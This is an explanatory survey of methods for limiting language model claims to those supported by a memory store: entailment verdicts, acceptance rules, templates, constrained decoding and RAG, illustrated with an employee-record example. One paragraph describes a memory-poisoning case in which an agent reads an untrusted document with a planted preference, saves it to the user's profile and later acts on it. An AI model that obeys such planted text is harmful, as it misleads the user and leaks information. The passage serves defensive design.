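# Restricting language model output to claims confirmed by a memory store, and measuring the claims that are not

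## What does it mean for a model to say only what its memory store confirms?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Training leaves a great deal of information in the model's weights, the numerical parameters used to make those predictions. But a statement produced from the weights comes with no record of its source, and the weights contain no information beyond the training data. Many systems therefore connect the model to a memory store, a collection of records outside the weights, such as a personnel database, a set of documents, or notes that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) has saved from earlier sessions. Some operators also require the model to state only what those records confirm. Whether an answer meets that requirement depends on how a few terms are defined, and researchers do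 not all define them the same way.

Records usually reach the model through retrieval, in which a search program selects records relevant to the user's question and copies them into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) describes such a system for maps. The user clicks on a point, code collects map features and population figures for the area within walking distance, and the finished numbers go into the prompt as a short brief. The model may not use the retrieved evidence. Perez reviews earlier experiments in which models overrode correct context with information from their weights.

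A long answer makes several statements, so checking it starts with splitting it into claims. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) define a verifiable claim as a short statement of a standalone event or state. They chose this unit as a compromise, because a whole sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, while the smallest possible fragments often lose the context that a checker needs. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give examples of such missing context in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A checker can't verify "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" is still uncheckable because it has no date, but adding "when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" makes it checkable. A checker can verify "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" only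 by knowing when it was said.

A claim-level judge, often also a language model, then compares each claim with the records and labels it. In one worked example from *SEVA* (2026), the judge receives the claim that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, along with a source that mentions 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The judge matches the number of participants but flags the number of countries, and labels the whole claim "Not Attributable".

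### A store with four records

Suppose a company's assistant has the following four records, and a user asks it about an employee, Dana Ortiz, on 1 December 2026.

1. Dana Ortiz joined the Lisbon office on 3 March 2025.
2. She transferred to Porto on 1 June 2026.
3. She is not authorised to approve refunds.
4. Everyone on the Porto staff completed fire training in October 2026.

The assistant might reply that she transferred to Porto in June 2026, which the store confirms. It might add that she moved because of a promotion. Nothing in the store confirms that reason, even though many transfers come with promotions and the sentence reads well.

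### Entailment and the three verdicts

Entailment is the relation that separates those two statements. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) defines it through possible worlds. A set of sentences entails another sentence if that sentence is true in every possible world where the whole set is true. The facts vary between worlds, but the meanings of the words stay the same. "Tom is thin" therefore entails "Tom is not overweight", although nothing in the grammatical form of the two sentences guarantees it. Entailment is narrower than implicature, which covers what a listener would naturally think a speaker is suggesting. "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests that others failed but doesn't entail it, because the sentence is also true in a world where everybody passed.

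Write $W(R)$ for the set of worlds in which every record in the store is true, and $W(c)$ for the worlds in which the claim $c$ is true. A judge can then reach three verdicts:

- **Supported:** $W(R) \subseteq W(c)$. Every world that fits the records makes the claim true.
- **Contradicted:** $W(R) \cap W(c) = \emptyset$. No world that fits the records makes it true.
- **Not established:** neither condition holds. Some worlds that fit the records make the claim true and others make it false.

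The promotion claim is not established, because the four records fit a world in which Ortiz was promoted and also one in which she instead asked to live nearer her parents. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) uses the same partition for formal knowledge bases and requires the store to be consistent. If two records contradict each other, no world fits both, so $W(R)$ is empty and every claim counts as both supported and contradicted.

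People who label claims read the evidence and decide, rather than enumerating possible worlds. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this practice "entailment by democracy". Annotation guidelines then set the boundaries between verdicts by convention. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators label 185,445 claims against Wikipedia as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Their guidance included the claim "Shakira is Canadian", paired with a sentence calling her a Colombian singer. The correct label was NotEnoughInfo rather than Refuted, because people can hold two citizenships and annotators were not to use their own knowledge of the world. The annotation rules in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) explicitly cover claims like the promotion one, stating that "sounds likely" is not entailment.

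A judge cannot exclude background knowledge entirely, though. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim the judge has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Judges must decide how much background knowledge to allow, because allowing none would reject many claims that any reader would accept, while allowing it freely would pass claims the store never contained. Two careful judges can decide this differently.

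### The closed-world and open-world rules

Three verdicts do not yet decide what the system may tell the user. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, set out two rules that do. Under the closed-world rule, a system accepts a claim only if the records positively support every part of it, so that silence in the store means rejection. The open-world rule is the opposite: accept unless the records contradict the claim. For a claim $c$ with parts $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and a store $R$, with $\models$ for "entails" and $\neg$ for "not", the rules are

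$$\text{closed world: accept } c \iff \text{for every } c_i \text{ there is some } S_i \subseteq R \text{ with } S_i \models c_i$$

$$\text{open world: reject } c \iff \text{there is some } S \subseteq R \text{ with } S \models \neg c$$

Each $S$ is a group of one or more records, so several records may together support a claim, and different parts of the claim may rely on different records. In the claim "She transferred to Porto in June 2026 because of a promotion", suppose the records support the person, the place and the month but not the reason. The closed-world rule rejects the whole claim, while the open-world rule accepts it.

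The closed-world and open-world rules treat supported and contradicted claims the same way. They differ only on claims that the store neither supports nor contradicts, and this difference matters more the less the store contains. With an empty store, the closed-world rule releases nothing of substance and the open-world rule releases practically everything. An operator who wants the model held to its records therefore needs the closed-world rule, even though the system will then withhold some true statements. The judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies this rule in ordinary language. Under the prompt, a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and the judge should label it unfaithful when in doubt. Experiments are needed to determine whether judges follow these instructions.

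Database theorists also use the terms "closed-world" and "open-world", but for assumptions about the world, whereas the rules above concern only what a system accepts. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the database sense with a small store about Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship. The store has no statement that she was an Australian citizen. The closed-world assumption treats that missing statement as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

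The closed-world assumption and the closed-world rule have much the same effect on positive claims, because neither lets the system assert Australian citizenship. They differ on negative claims. The store contains nothing about budgets, so under the closed-world assumption "Ortiz has no budget role" is true and the assistant could assert it. Under the closed-world rule, the claim lacks support, so the assistant has to leave it out.

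Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, describe an intermediate position, the local closed-world assumption, under which absence counts as falsity only for kinds of fact marked as complete in the store. This seems the right way to let a store support negative claims. If the company kept a full list of budget holders and recorded that it was full, the absence of Ortiz's name would be evidence that Ortiz is not a budget holder, but nothing in the Ortiz store is marked as complete. Razniewski and colleagues consider the wider closed-world assumption reasonable for a corporate database that holds all employees and orders.

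### Six claims about Dana Ortiz

The table applies both acceptance rules to six claims the assistant might make on 1 December 2026.

| Claim | Verdict | Closed-world rule | Open-world rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| She transferred to Porto in June 2026 | Supported (record 2) | Accept | Accept |
| She can approve refunds | Contradicted (record 3) | Reject | Reject |
| She has no budget role | Not established | Reject | Accept |
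| She completed fire training in October 2026 | Supported (records 2 and 4) | Accept | Accept |
| She moved because of a promotion | Not established | Reject | Accept |
| She works in Lisbon | Contradicted (record 2) | Reject | Reject |

The transfer claim is easy to check because it nearly restates one record. The refund claim is nearly as easy, provided the judge notices the word "not"; the claim and the record otherwise share most of their words. The budget claim also depends on negation but is harder, because there is no record to compare it with and a hasty judge may read the refund record as covering budgets in general.

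No record mentions Ortiz and fire training together, but the claim about her training follows from her place on the Porto staff and the record about that staff. The records don't imply the promotion, though a reader might guess it. The Lisbon claim was true for more than a year but no longer is, and record 1, taken alone, still seems to support it.

The verdicts on fire training and Lisbon are less secure than the table suggests. Both rest on an ordinary reading of record 2, that the transfer ended Ortiz's post in Lisbon and that her post in Porto continues until a later record ends it. A strict judge could reject that reading. All four records are consistent with Ortiz having resigned in August, in which case she may never have had the training. By the caution that Thorne and colleagues urged for Shakira, "works in Lisbon" might also change from contradicted to not established, since a person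 can transfer to one office and still spend part of the week at another. Under the closed-world rule, the Lisbon claim fails on either reading, but the fire-training claim changes from accept to reject on the strict one. What the user reads can therefore depend on a convention about how long a stored fact lasts.

### Support and truth

None of these verdicts settles whether a claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues define support by an intuitive test: given a source P and a statement s, would a typical listener agree to "According to P, s"? They leave the quality of P to a separate evaluation on purpose. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, write the gap as two implications that do not hold:

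$$\text{Supported}(c) \not\Rightarrow \text{True}(c) \qquad\qquad \neg\,\text{Supported}(c) \not\Rightarrow \neg\,\text{True}(c)$$

The memory store can confirm a claim that is false. If a clerk mistyped record 2 and Ortiz in fact moved on 1 July, "She transferred to Porto in June 2026" is supported but false. If she really was promoted, the assistant still should not say so, because no record confirms it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the Games took place according to the document gives the true location but misreports the document. Records can also go out of date without anyone making a mistake. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a genuine booking confirmation remains traceable after the customer has cancelled the booking.

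Even if the user wants truth, support is a more practical standard, mostly because a judge with the records can check it. Checking truth requires some authority outside the system, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and at times controversial. Requiring support also lets the user trace a wrong claim to a wrong record, which someone can then correct.

Researchers disagree about how to classify claims that a reference neither confirms nor contradicts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels each claim true, false or unknown relative to a chosen reference, such as a database or a document, and calls only the false ones hallucinations. A stricter standard, from He and colleagues, requires a claim in the input to support every claim in the output. The stricter standard applies to a system that may state only what its store confirms, so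 an ungrounded claim is any claim that the records contradict or fail to establish.

### Where a system can intervene

He and Yu distinguish three places where a designer can enforce the requirement, one of which is entry to the store. They describe an agent that reads an untrusted document with a planted statement that the user prefers public disclosure. A background process condenses the statement into the user's profile, and in a later session the agent says, "You asked me to share this information publicly." By then the false record looks like any other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) observes that a stored item can update other items, so the error may also have spread. In the Ortiz store, an entry check would keep out a colleague's guess about a promotion, or at least label it as a guess.

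A designer can next apply the restriction at generation. He and Yu filter the records before they reach the prompt, so that it includes only those that suit the task and the person asking. A designer can also restrict the wording. A template such as "[name] transferred to [office] on [date]", filled in from record 2, has no gap for a reason for the transfer, such as a promotion.

The last is release, where a gate splits the finished draft into claims, has a judge compare each one with the store, and then blocks, removes or sends back whatever fails. He and Yu argue that control over the store cannot replace this step, because a model can invent biographical details even when every record is flawless. A release gate cannot replace control over the store either. If the clerk typed the wrong month, the gate will pass it, since it compares the draft with that same record.

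## How do templates and decoding constraints restrict what a model can state?

A release gate works on a finished draft, while templates and decoding constraints limit what the draft can contain. These methods differ in how much of the wording they leave to the model. With a full template, the model writes none of it. With symbolic references, the model writes the sentences except for the names, dates and numbers that come from the store. With constrained decoding, it selects each piece of text from a list that code computes from the store. Unsupported claims can still enter wherever the wording is left to the model, or through mistakes in the patterns and the code.

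### Full templates

A template system needs sentence patterns with gaps, and code that chooses a pattern and fills the gaps. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, describe one way to choose the pattern. Their input is a set of triples, each a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Mozart, birthplace, Salzburg). Each rule lists the relations it can put into words, and the code looks for a rule whose list exactly matches the relations in the input. If it finds none, it writes out the largest group of triples that some rule covers, then repeats the search with the rest. If no rule covers a triple, the system outputs the triple's three parts in a row.

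If a template's wording matches the record's meaning and the code fills each gap from the right field, the sentence restates the record and the store supports it. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) accept that carefully built templates can give strict guarantees against hallucination, but note that they take a lot of manual work, suit only one domain, and may sound robotic.

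The guarantee holds only if the template's wording matches what the records mean. If the template read "[name] earned a promotion to [office] on [date]", the system would report every transfer in Dana Ortiz's company as a promotion. Templates also miss claims that the store supports indirectly. Records 2 and 4 together imply that Ortiz had fire training, but the system won't mention it unless someone has written a rule that applies a statement about all Porto staff to each person in Porto.

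### Templates that a model writes in advance

A language model can do much of the manual work by writing the patterns once, as program code that then runs without the model. Warczyński and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, sets of triples with a reference text for each, and asked it for Python code that would turn each set into its text. They kept a rule if its output came within five character edits of the reference. Processing the original training data took just under seven hours and produced 3,408 rules.

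Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, used LLM agents to write a text generation program without reference texts. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. One designed the program, another wrote its functions, and a third wrote test cases. A separate model checked whether each output matched its input, and the program went back for repair when one did not.

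Both studies used WebNLG, a benchmark of small sets of triples, and language-processing experts marked errors in the output. The table gives the percentage of texts with each kind of error, and the same figures for a Llama model that wrote directly from the triples. A major hallucination is a claim that the data do not support, while a minor one is a slip such as a misspelt name.

| Error | Rules, Warczyński and colleagues | Direct, same study | Rules, Lango and Dušek | Direct, same study |
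|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucination | 13 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Minor hallucination | 4 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Omission | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Disfluency | 13 | 19 | 19 | 22 |
| Repetition | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The two studies disagree on unsupported facts. In the earlier study, the rules produced them in about ten of 75 texts and the model they were meant to replace did so in about five of 75, a difference of only about five texts. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some of the example texts contained hallucinations from a language model, which were then carried into the rules. They add that the Llama model may have seen WebNLG during training.

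The later result is better, but with zero errors in 100 texts, the rules could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. When Lango and Dušek ran a language-model judge over the whole test set, it flagged unsupported additions in 2.9% of the texts from the rules and 4.4% of those from the Llama model.

Templates have a clearer advantage when the records conflict with what a model learned in training. Lango and Dušek used a test set with the names in real facts switched around. The judge flagged additions in 21% of the Llama model's texts and 7% of the rules' texts. The 7% may be too high, because the same rules scored 3% on the original facts, and a Python program has no outside knowledge that would make it treat the two sets differently.

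The evidence on fluency is mixed. In both studies, the experts found slightly fewer disfluencies in the rule-based texts. The language-model judge favored the Llama texts, and on fictional entities it rated 94% of them grammatical, compared with 74% of the rule-based texts. But the judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that wrote the Llama texts, so I would give its judgments little weight. Neither study tested which texts ordinary readers prefer. Readers may also mind repeated patterns more in a long report than in the short WebNLG texts.

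The rules run quickly and are easy to repair. Lango and Dušek's program generated the text for the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the Llama model took 6,360 seconds on a graphics card. Two programmers took about ten seconds on average to find the line of code behind a given word, and they fixed nearly every omission within five minutes. Unlike a correction to a model's answer, a correction to a template carries over to every later sentence that uses it.

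### Symbolic references

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues introduced SymGen, a method that lets the model write everything in a sentence except the values. The model receives the records as named fields. Where it would normally write a value, it writes a reference to the field, and a program called a parser then replaces the reference with the stored value. Here is Ortiz's transfer in both forms.

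| Method | Before the values go in | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full template | [name] transferred to [office] on [date]. | Dana Ortiz transferred to Porto on 1 June 2026. |
| Symbolic references | After more than a year in [record1.office], [record2.name] moved to [record2.office] on [record2.date]. | After more than a year in Lisbon, Dana Ortiz moved to Porto on 1 June 2026. |

The parser guarantees that each inserted value is in the store, but it does not check the words between the values. "After more than a year in" happens to be right, but the parser would also have accepted "After earning a promotion in". Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

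The model can also put a correct value in the wrong gap. If it had referred to record 1's date instead of record 2's, the user would read that Ortiz moved to Porto on 3 March 2025. The store contradicts that sentence, even though every value in it is genuine. Checking that the gap holds a date would not catch the mistake.

Such mistakes were rare in the SymGen experiments. Three of the authors checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and judged more than 99.5% of them correct, for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Searching finished text for matching values and then attaching references got only 35% to 46% right, because several statistics in a game often share the same number. But even at 99.5% per reference, if errors are independent, roughly one in six reports with 40 references would contain a wrong one.

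References also make the text easier to check, because a reader can hover over a number to see where it came from. In a study with 60 participants, the references cut the average time to judge a summary by 20%. Participants were no more likely to find the errors but felt about 5% more confident in their answers, which is a reason for some caution about presenting references as a safeguard.

*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) addresses the wrong-gap problem in statistical reports by taking the choice of value away from the model. Before any writing starts, code fixes each claim's source, numbers and direction, and how strongly the report may state it. The model then writes only short connecting paragraphs. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) leaves more to the model but checks the result. The display program compares each number with the structured claim it refers to, under a stated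 policy such as exact equality or rounding, and marks the number as verified only if they agree. Other numbers appear without a mark, which is useful to a reader who understands the mark, but a system under the closed-world rule would have to remove them.

### Decoding along a tree of stored facts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding program picks one. Constrained decoding steps in just before the pick. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. If $s$ is the text so far and $A(s)$ the set of allowed next tokens, the new probability of token $t$ is

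$$P_C(t \mid s) = \begin{cases} P(t \mid s) / Z(s) & \text{if } t \in A(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{u \in A(s)} P(u \mid s)$$

To restrict a model to stored facts, the designer writes each fact as a string of tokens and merges strings that begin alike into a prefix tree. The three records about Ortiz share the branch "Dana Ortiz", which then divides into "joined", "transferred" and "is". Suppose the model has written "Dana Ortiz transferred to" and gives Madrid a probability of 0.6, Porto 0.3, and all other tokens combined 0.1. Only Porto continues a stored fact, so the decoder sets its probability to one and all others to zero. After "Dana Ortiz is", the only branch is "not", so the model cannot omit the negation in record 3.

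In *ReFactX*, Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues (2025) built such a tree from 800 million facts in Wikidata, a public database. The model writes freely until it produces the command "Fact". The constraint then applies until the model completes one fact. In one example, the model was generating a fact about the birth date of the film director Danny Boyle. Without the constraint, it would have followed his name with "born", but no stored fact begins that way. The highest-ranked allowed token was "date", which led to "date of birth" and then 20 October 1956. The tree takes up 95 GB on disk, and using it increased the time to generate 4,000 tokens by only 1.3%.

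Pozzi and colleagues compared models using ReFactX with the same models writing "facts" from their weights. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the percentage of answers that were correct, excluding replies such as "I don't know". A language model graded the answers. The figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Question set | Accuracy, weights only | Accuracy, ReFactX | Precision, weights only | Precision, ReFactX |
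|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.5 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 93.6 |
| Bank (private company data) | 18.3 | 42.8 | 23.1 | 50.0 |
| WebQSP | 80.5 | 63.5 | 82.1 | 85.2 |
| Mintaka | 82.0 | 56.0 | 83.7 | 91.8 |

Precision rose on all four sets. Accuracy fell on WebQSP and Mintaka, where the model could already answer most questions from its weights, so the constraint blocked many correct answers. An operator who wants only supported claims may accept that loss, since no record supported the blocked answers.

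Restricting a model to facts in the store does not guarantee correct answers. In the bank data, every fact generated under the constraint was a real entry in the store, but half the answers given were wrong or incomplete. Accuracy was especially low on questions that ask for a count, with less than 10% correct for the two largest models. To count, a model has to generate every relevant fact and recognise when it has reached the last one.

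A prefix tree also limits the model to facts that are explicitly in the store. Ortiz's fire training is not a stored fact, so the model cannot generate it under the constraint. The model could generate records 2 and 4, then draw the conclusion in free text, but the constraint would not apply to that text. A tree that included every consequence of the records would let the model state such conclusions under the constraint, but someone would have to compute those consequences first.

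The order of the words in a fact also matters. A fact that starts with "Dana Ortiz" is hard to reach from the question "Who transferred to Porto?" because the model has to write the name before the office. For the bank data, Pozzi and colleagues added a reversed copy of each fact.

Rescaling causes another problem when the store has no answer. Suppose a user asks why Ortiz moved. With the constraint on, the model must complete some stored fact. It may give the date of the transfer, which is true and supported but doesn't answer the question. The system therefore needs a way to decline. ReFactX prompts the model to reply "I don't know" when it finds no proof, but also lets it assume that an event did not happen if it found no proof that it did. This is the closed-world assumption from database theory, and Wikidata is not complete enough to justify it. A negative answer can therefore be ungrounded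 even if every fact before it came from the tree.

### A valid path and a supported answer

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) puts whole chains of facts into the tree. The store is a knowledge graph, in which each fact links one entity to another. For every question, code collects the chains of up to two links that start from the entities in the question, writes them as sentences, and builds the tree from them. A small model trained for the task generates ten chains under the constraint and writes a candidate answer after each one without it. A larger general model then reads the chains and candidates and gives the final answer, also without the constraint.

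Luo and colleagues removed the constraint and measured how often the chain behind a correct answer existed in the graph. With the constraint, the figure was 100% by design. Without it, the figure fell to 48.1% on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of multi-step questions, while the share of questions answered correctly barely changed. On WebQSP, both the figure and the share of correct answers fell. In one WebQSP-style example, the unconstrained model gave Tampa as the birthplace of the American football player JaMarcus Russell, then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama.

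Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, interpret this result as showing that the two measures assess different properties. I think they are right. An operator who looked only at answers to ComplexWebQuestions would have concluded that the constraint did almost nothing. But if the user reads the reasoning, a false birthplace there is an ungrounded claim even when the final answer is right.

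A chain can also exist in the graph without supporting the answer. For the question "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?", the constrained model generated a chain from Ferguson to his child Thomas, and from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Luo and colleagues count this as faithful reasoning, and Hirsi Ali is the correct answer. But the chain does not entail that answer, because two people can have a child without being married.

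### Exact quotation

A system can stay very close to its records by quoting them, but models make mistakes even when the text to copy is in the prompt. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on contracts, scientific articles, program code and random character sequences. Three small open-weight models reproduced the requested passage exactly in 51.9% of cases on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, reached 56% on the contracts. In one typical error, a model copied a long key correctly except that it changed one capital P to lower case. In another, it stopped after the first sentence of a longer passage.

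Simple copying rules did not help. A decoder that allowed only continuations found in the source scored 51.6%, no better than ordinary decoding, and one that always copied the longest matching continuation scored 26.3%. Neither reliably identified where the requested passage began and ended.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, CopyGen, adds small trained components to an unchanged model. One decides when to start copying, and another proposes how many tokens to copy. CopyGen then goes through the proposed passage token by token. At each position it computes the source margin, the model's score for the next source token minus its score for the best alternative:

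$$\Delta = o[x] - \max_{v \neq x} o[v]$$

Here $x$ is the source token and $o$ is the list of scores. Correct copies usually have a large positive margin, and incorrect copies have margins clustered near zero, so a trained correction raises or lowers the margin slightly. CopyGen outputs the passage up to the first token whose corrected margin does not meet the threshold. The average rate of exact copies rose to 70.3%.

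CopyGen's correction is learned, so it makes exact copies more likely but does not guarantee them. If the quotation is a complete record, a designer can guarantee an exact copy more simply by having the model name the record and using code to insert the text, as with symbolic references.

An exact quotation can still mislead. "Authorised to approve refunds" is a word-for-word extract from record 3, and it reverses the record's meaning.

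### Do constraints make models reason worse?

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reviews the dispute over whether format requirements impair a model's reasoning. It starts with a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, which found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON (a standard layout for structured data), and that stricter requirements caused larger losses. A later causal analysis found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

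Part of the disagreement arises because experimenters who want JSON usually ask for it in the prompt and also enforce it in the decoder, which mixes the effects of the two. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured these effects separately in *The Format Tax*. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. For the six open-weight models, they compared reasoning results in 72 combinations of model, task and format. Thirty-nine showed a significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect appeared even when the prompt asked for the format but the decoder didn't enforce it. The prompt lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average and the decoder by 1.6. Letting the model reason in ordinary prose first and then put the result into the format recovered most of the loss.

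Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt alone asked for the format. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, was almost unaffected by a request for XML, another structured format, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML. A designer should therefore test the particular model and decoder together.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. The comparison must keep the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer the same, and the constraint must allow the correct answer. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer, made of $T$ tokens, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to it. Masking divides the probability of each correct token by $Z_t$, so

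$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(y^*)$$

The inequality holds because no $Z_t$ can exceed one. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and 20% of the probability at one step lies on forbidden tokens, masking raises the answer's probability to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the model puts no probability on forbidden tokens at any step of the answer, the probability stays at 0.6. If the constraint forbids the correct answer, the probability of that answer falls to zero.

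Their experiments with open-weight models are consistent with the proof. With the prompt and expected format held fixed, masking that enforced both the format and basic facts about the answer consistently matched or beat ordinary decoding. Most of the gain came from enforcing the facts, such as that the answer must have exactly four letters when the task asks for the last letters of four names. Constraints on the reasoning had mixed results. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

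These results settle much of the dispute about formats, but a tree of facts also restricts content. ReFactX lost 26 points of accuracy on Mintaka even though Pozzi and colleagues used the same prompt with and without the constraint. This loss is consistent with the proof. ReFactX inserts facts in the middle of the reasoning, which changes the text that follows, and the store may lack a fact needed for the correct answer. For constraints that act on reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues show only that accuracy can rise or fall. How much a fact tree reduces accuracy therefore depends mainly on what the store contains and how easily the model can reach it.

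### Templates and checked quotations in one system

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between templates and a language model. The system helps users explore structured arguments, such as those in *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about who owned a baseball. A conventional program without a language model computes which conclusions follow from the rules and assumptions, and labels each one accepted, rejected or undecided.

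The system generates its explanations from templates. A glossary gives each symbol a description in ordinary English and, where needed, a separate wording for its negation, so no model is needed to place the "not". Rules become IF/THEN sentences, with "necessarily" for rules that allow no exceptions and "normally" for the others. Users can explore and edit a whole case without calling a model.

Users can also ask questions in their own words, which a model answers. The model receives passages from the case documents and the program's current labels, and is told to quote word for word and cite the file. Before the user sees anything, the server checks each citation against the document collection and each quotation against the passages it supplied. If a draft fails, the server returns it to the model once with a description of the problem. If the second draft fails, the user gets a short notice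 instead of an answer.

Bowers and colleagues also test each model before offering it on their hosted service. The model must pass every case in a test suite on every repetition, and any label it reports must match the program's. The check on individual answers covers only citations and quotations. A model that passed the suite could still report that a conclusion was accepted when the program had rejected it, and the server would let the answer through if its quotations were exact.

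## How well do models keep to retrieved records when they write freely?

Most assistants that work from a memory store put records into the prompt, tell the model to rely on them, and let it write free text, without templates or a restricted decoder. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It is easy to build and can answer questions that nobody wrote a template for, but the model can still make claims that the records don't support.

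### From the question to the answer

In advance, a program splits the store into short passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. When a user asks a question, the program converts it the same way and finds the few passages with the nearest vectors. It copies these into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction such as "use only the information provided".

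Suppose a user asks why Dana Ortiz moved to Porto. The search returns record 2, which gives the office and the date. The record and the instruction change the probability of every token the model might write, but they don't reduce any to zero. After "She transferred to Porto on 1 June 2026", "following a promotion" is still a likely continuation because the training text contained many sentences like that. A better search program wouldn't help, since no record gives a reason for the move.

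### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this gap-filling to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out one from the others. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

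Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, and abstaining earns nothing, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores ends up with one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for a guess becomes

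$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 points under the usual scoring, but loses 1.4 under the new one.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave models trivia questions to answer from their weights alone. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right overall, and its later GPT-5 got 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions, while o3 declined 1.9%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 answered 64.3% correctly and o3 58.2%.

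Better scoring would only partly solve the problem for an assistant restricted to its memory store. It would still reward a model for stating a claim that it learned in training and assigns a 95% probability, even if no record supports it.

### When the prompt contains everything the answer needs

He and colleagues' benchmark, PIC-Bench (Precise Information Control), separates the model's own additions from search failures by supplying the claims directly. Each sample gives the model an instruction and a list of claims, free of duplicates and contradictions, that is sufficient to carry out the instruction. In the full setting, the answer must include every claim on the list and nothing else. In the partial setting, the model may choose the relevant claims but still may not add any. The benchmark has about 1,200 samples across eight tasks.

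| Task | Setting | Average claims supplied | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityBios | Full | 50.5 | Biographies |
| PopBios-P | Full | 20.1 | Short biographies of well-known people |
| PopBios-CF | Full | 20.1 | The same biographies under another famous person's name |
| ELI5 | Full | 12.5 | Simple explanations of complex topics |
| AskHistorians | Full | 19.2 | Answers to questions about history |
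| ExpertQA | Full | 13.5 | Answers to specialist questions |
| FACTS | Partial | 63.5 | Answers based on a long document |
| XSum | Partial | 30.6 | Summaries of BBC news articles |

In PopBios-CF, the listed claims contradict what the model learned in training. In one sample, the claims were originally about Erwin Schrödinger, but the model must use them to write about Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics.

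A program splits each answer into claims, and a language-model judge checks them against the list. The score is support precision for the partial tasks and $F_1$ for the full tasks. $F_1$ combines support precision with the share of the supplied claims that appear in the answer. He and colleagues found that no model they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a perfect answer more than 30% of the time on the full tasks or more than 70% on the partial ones.

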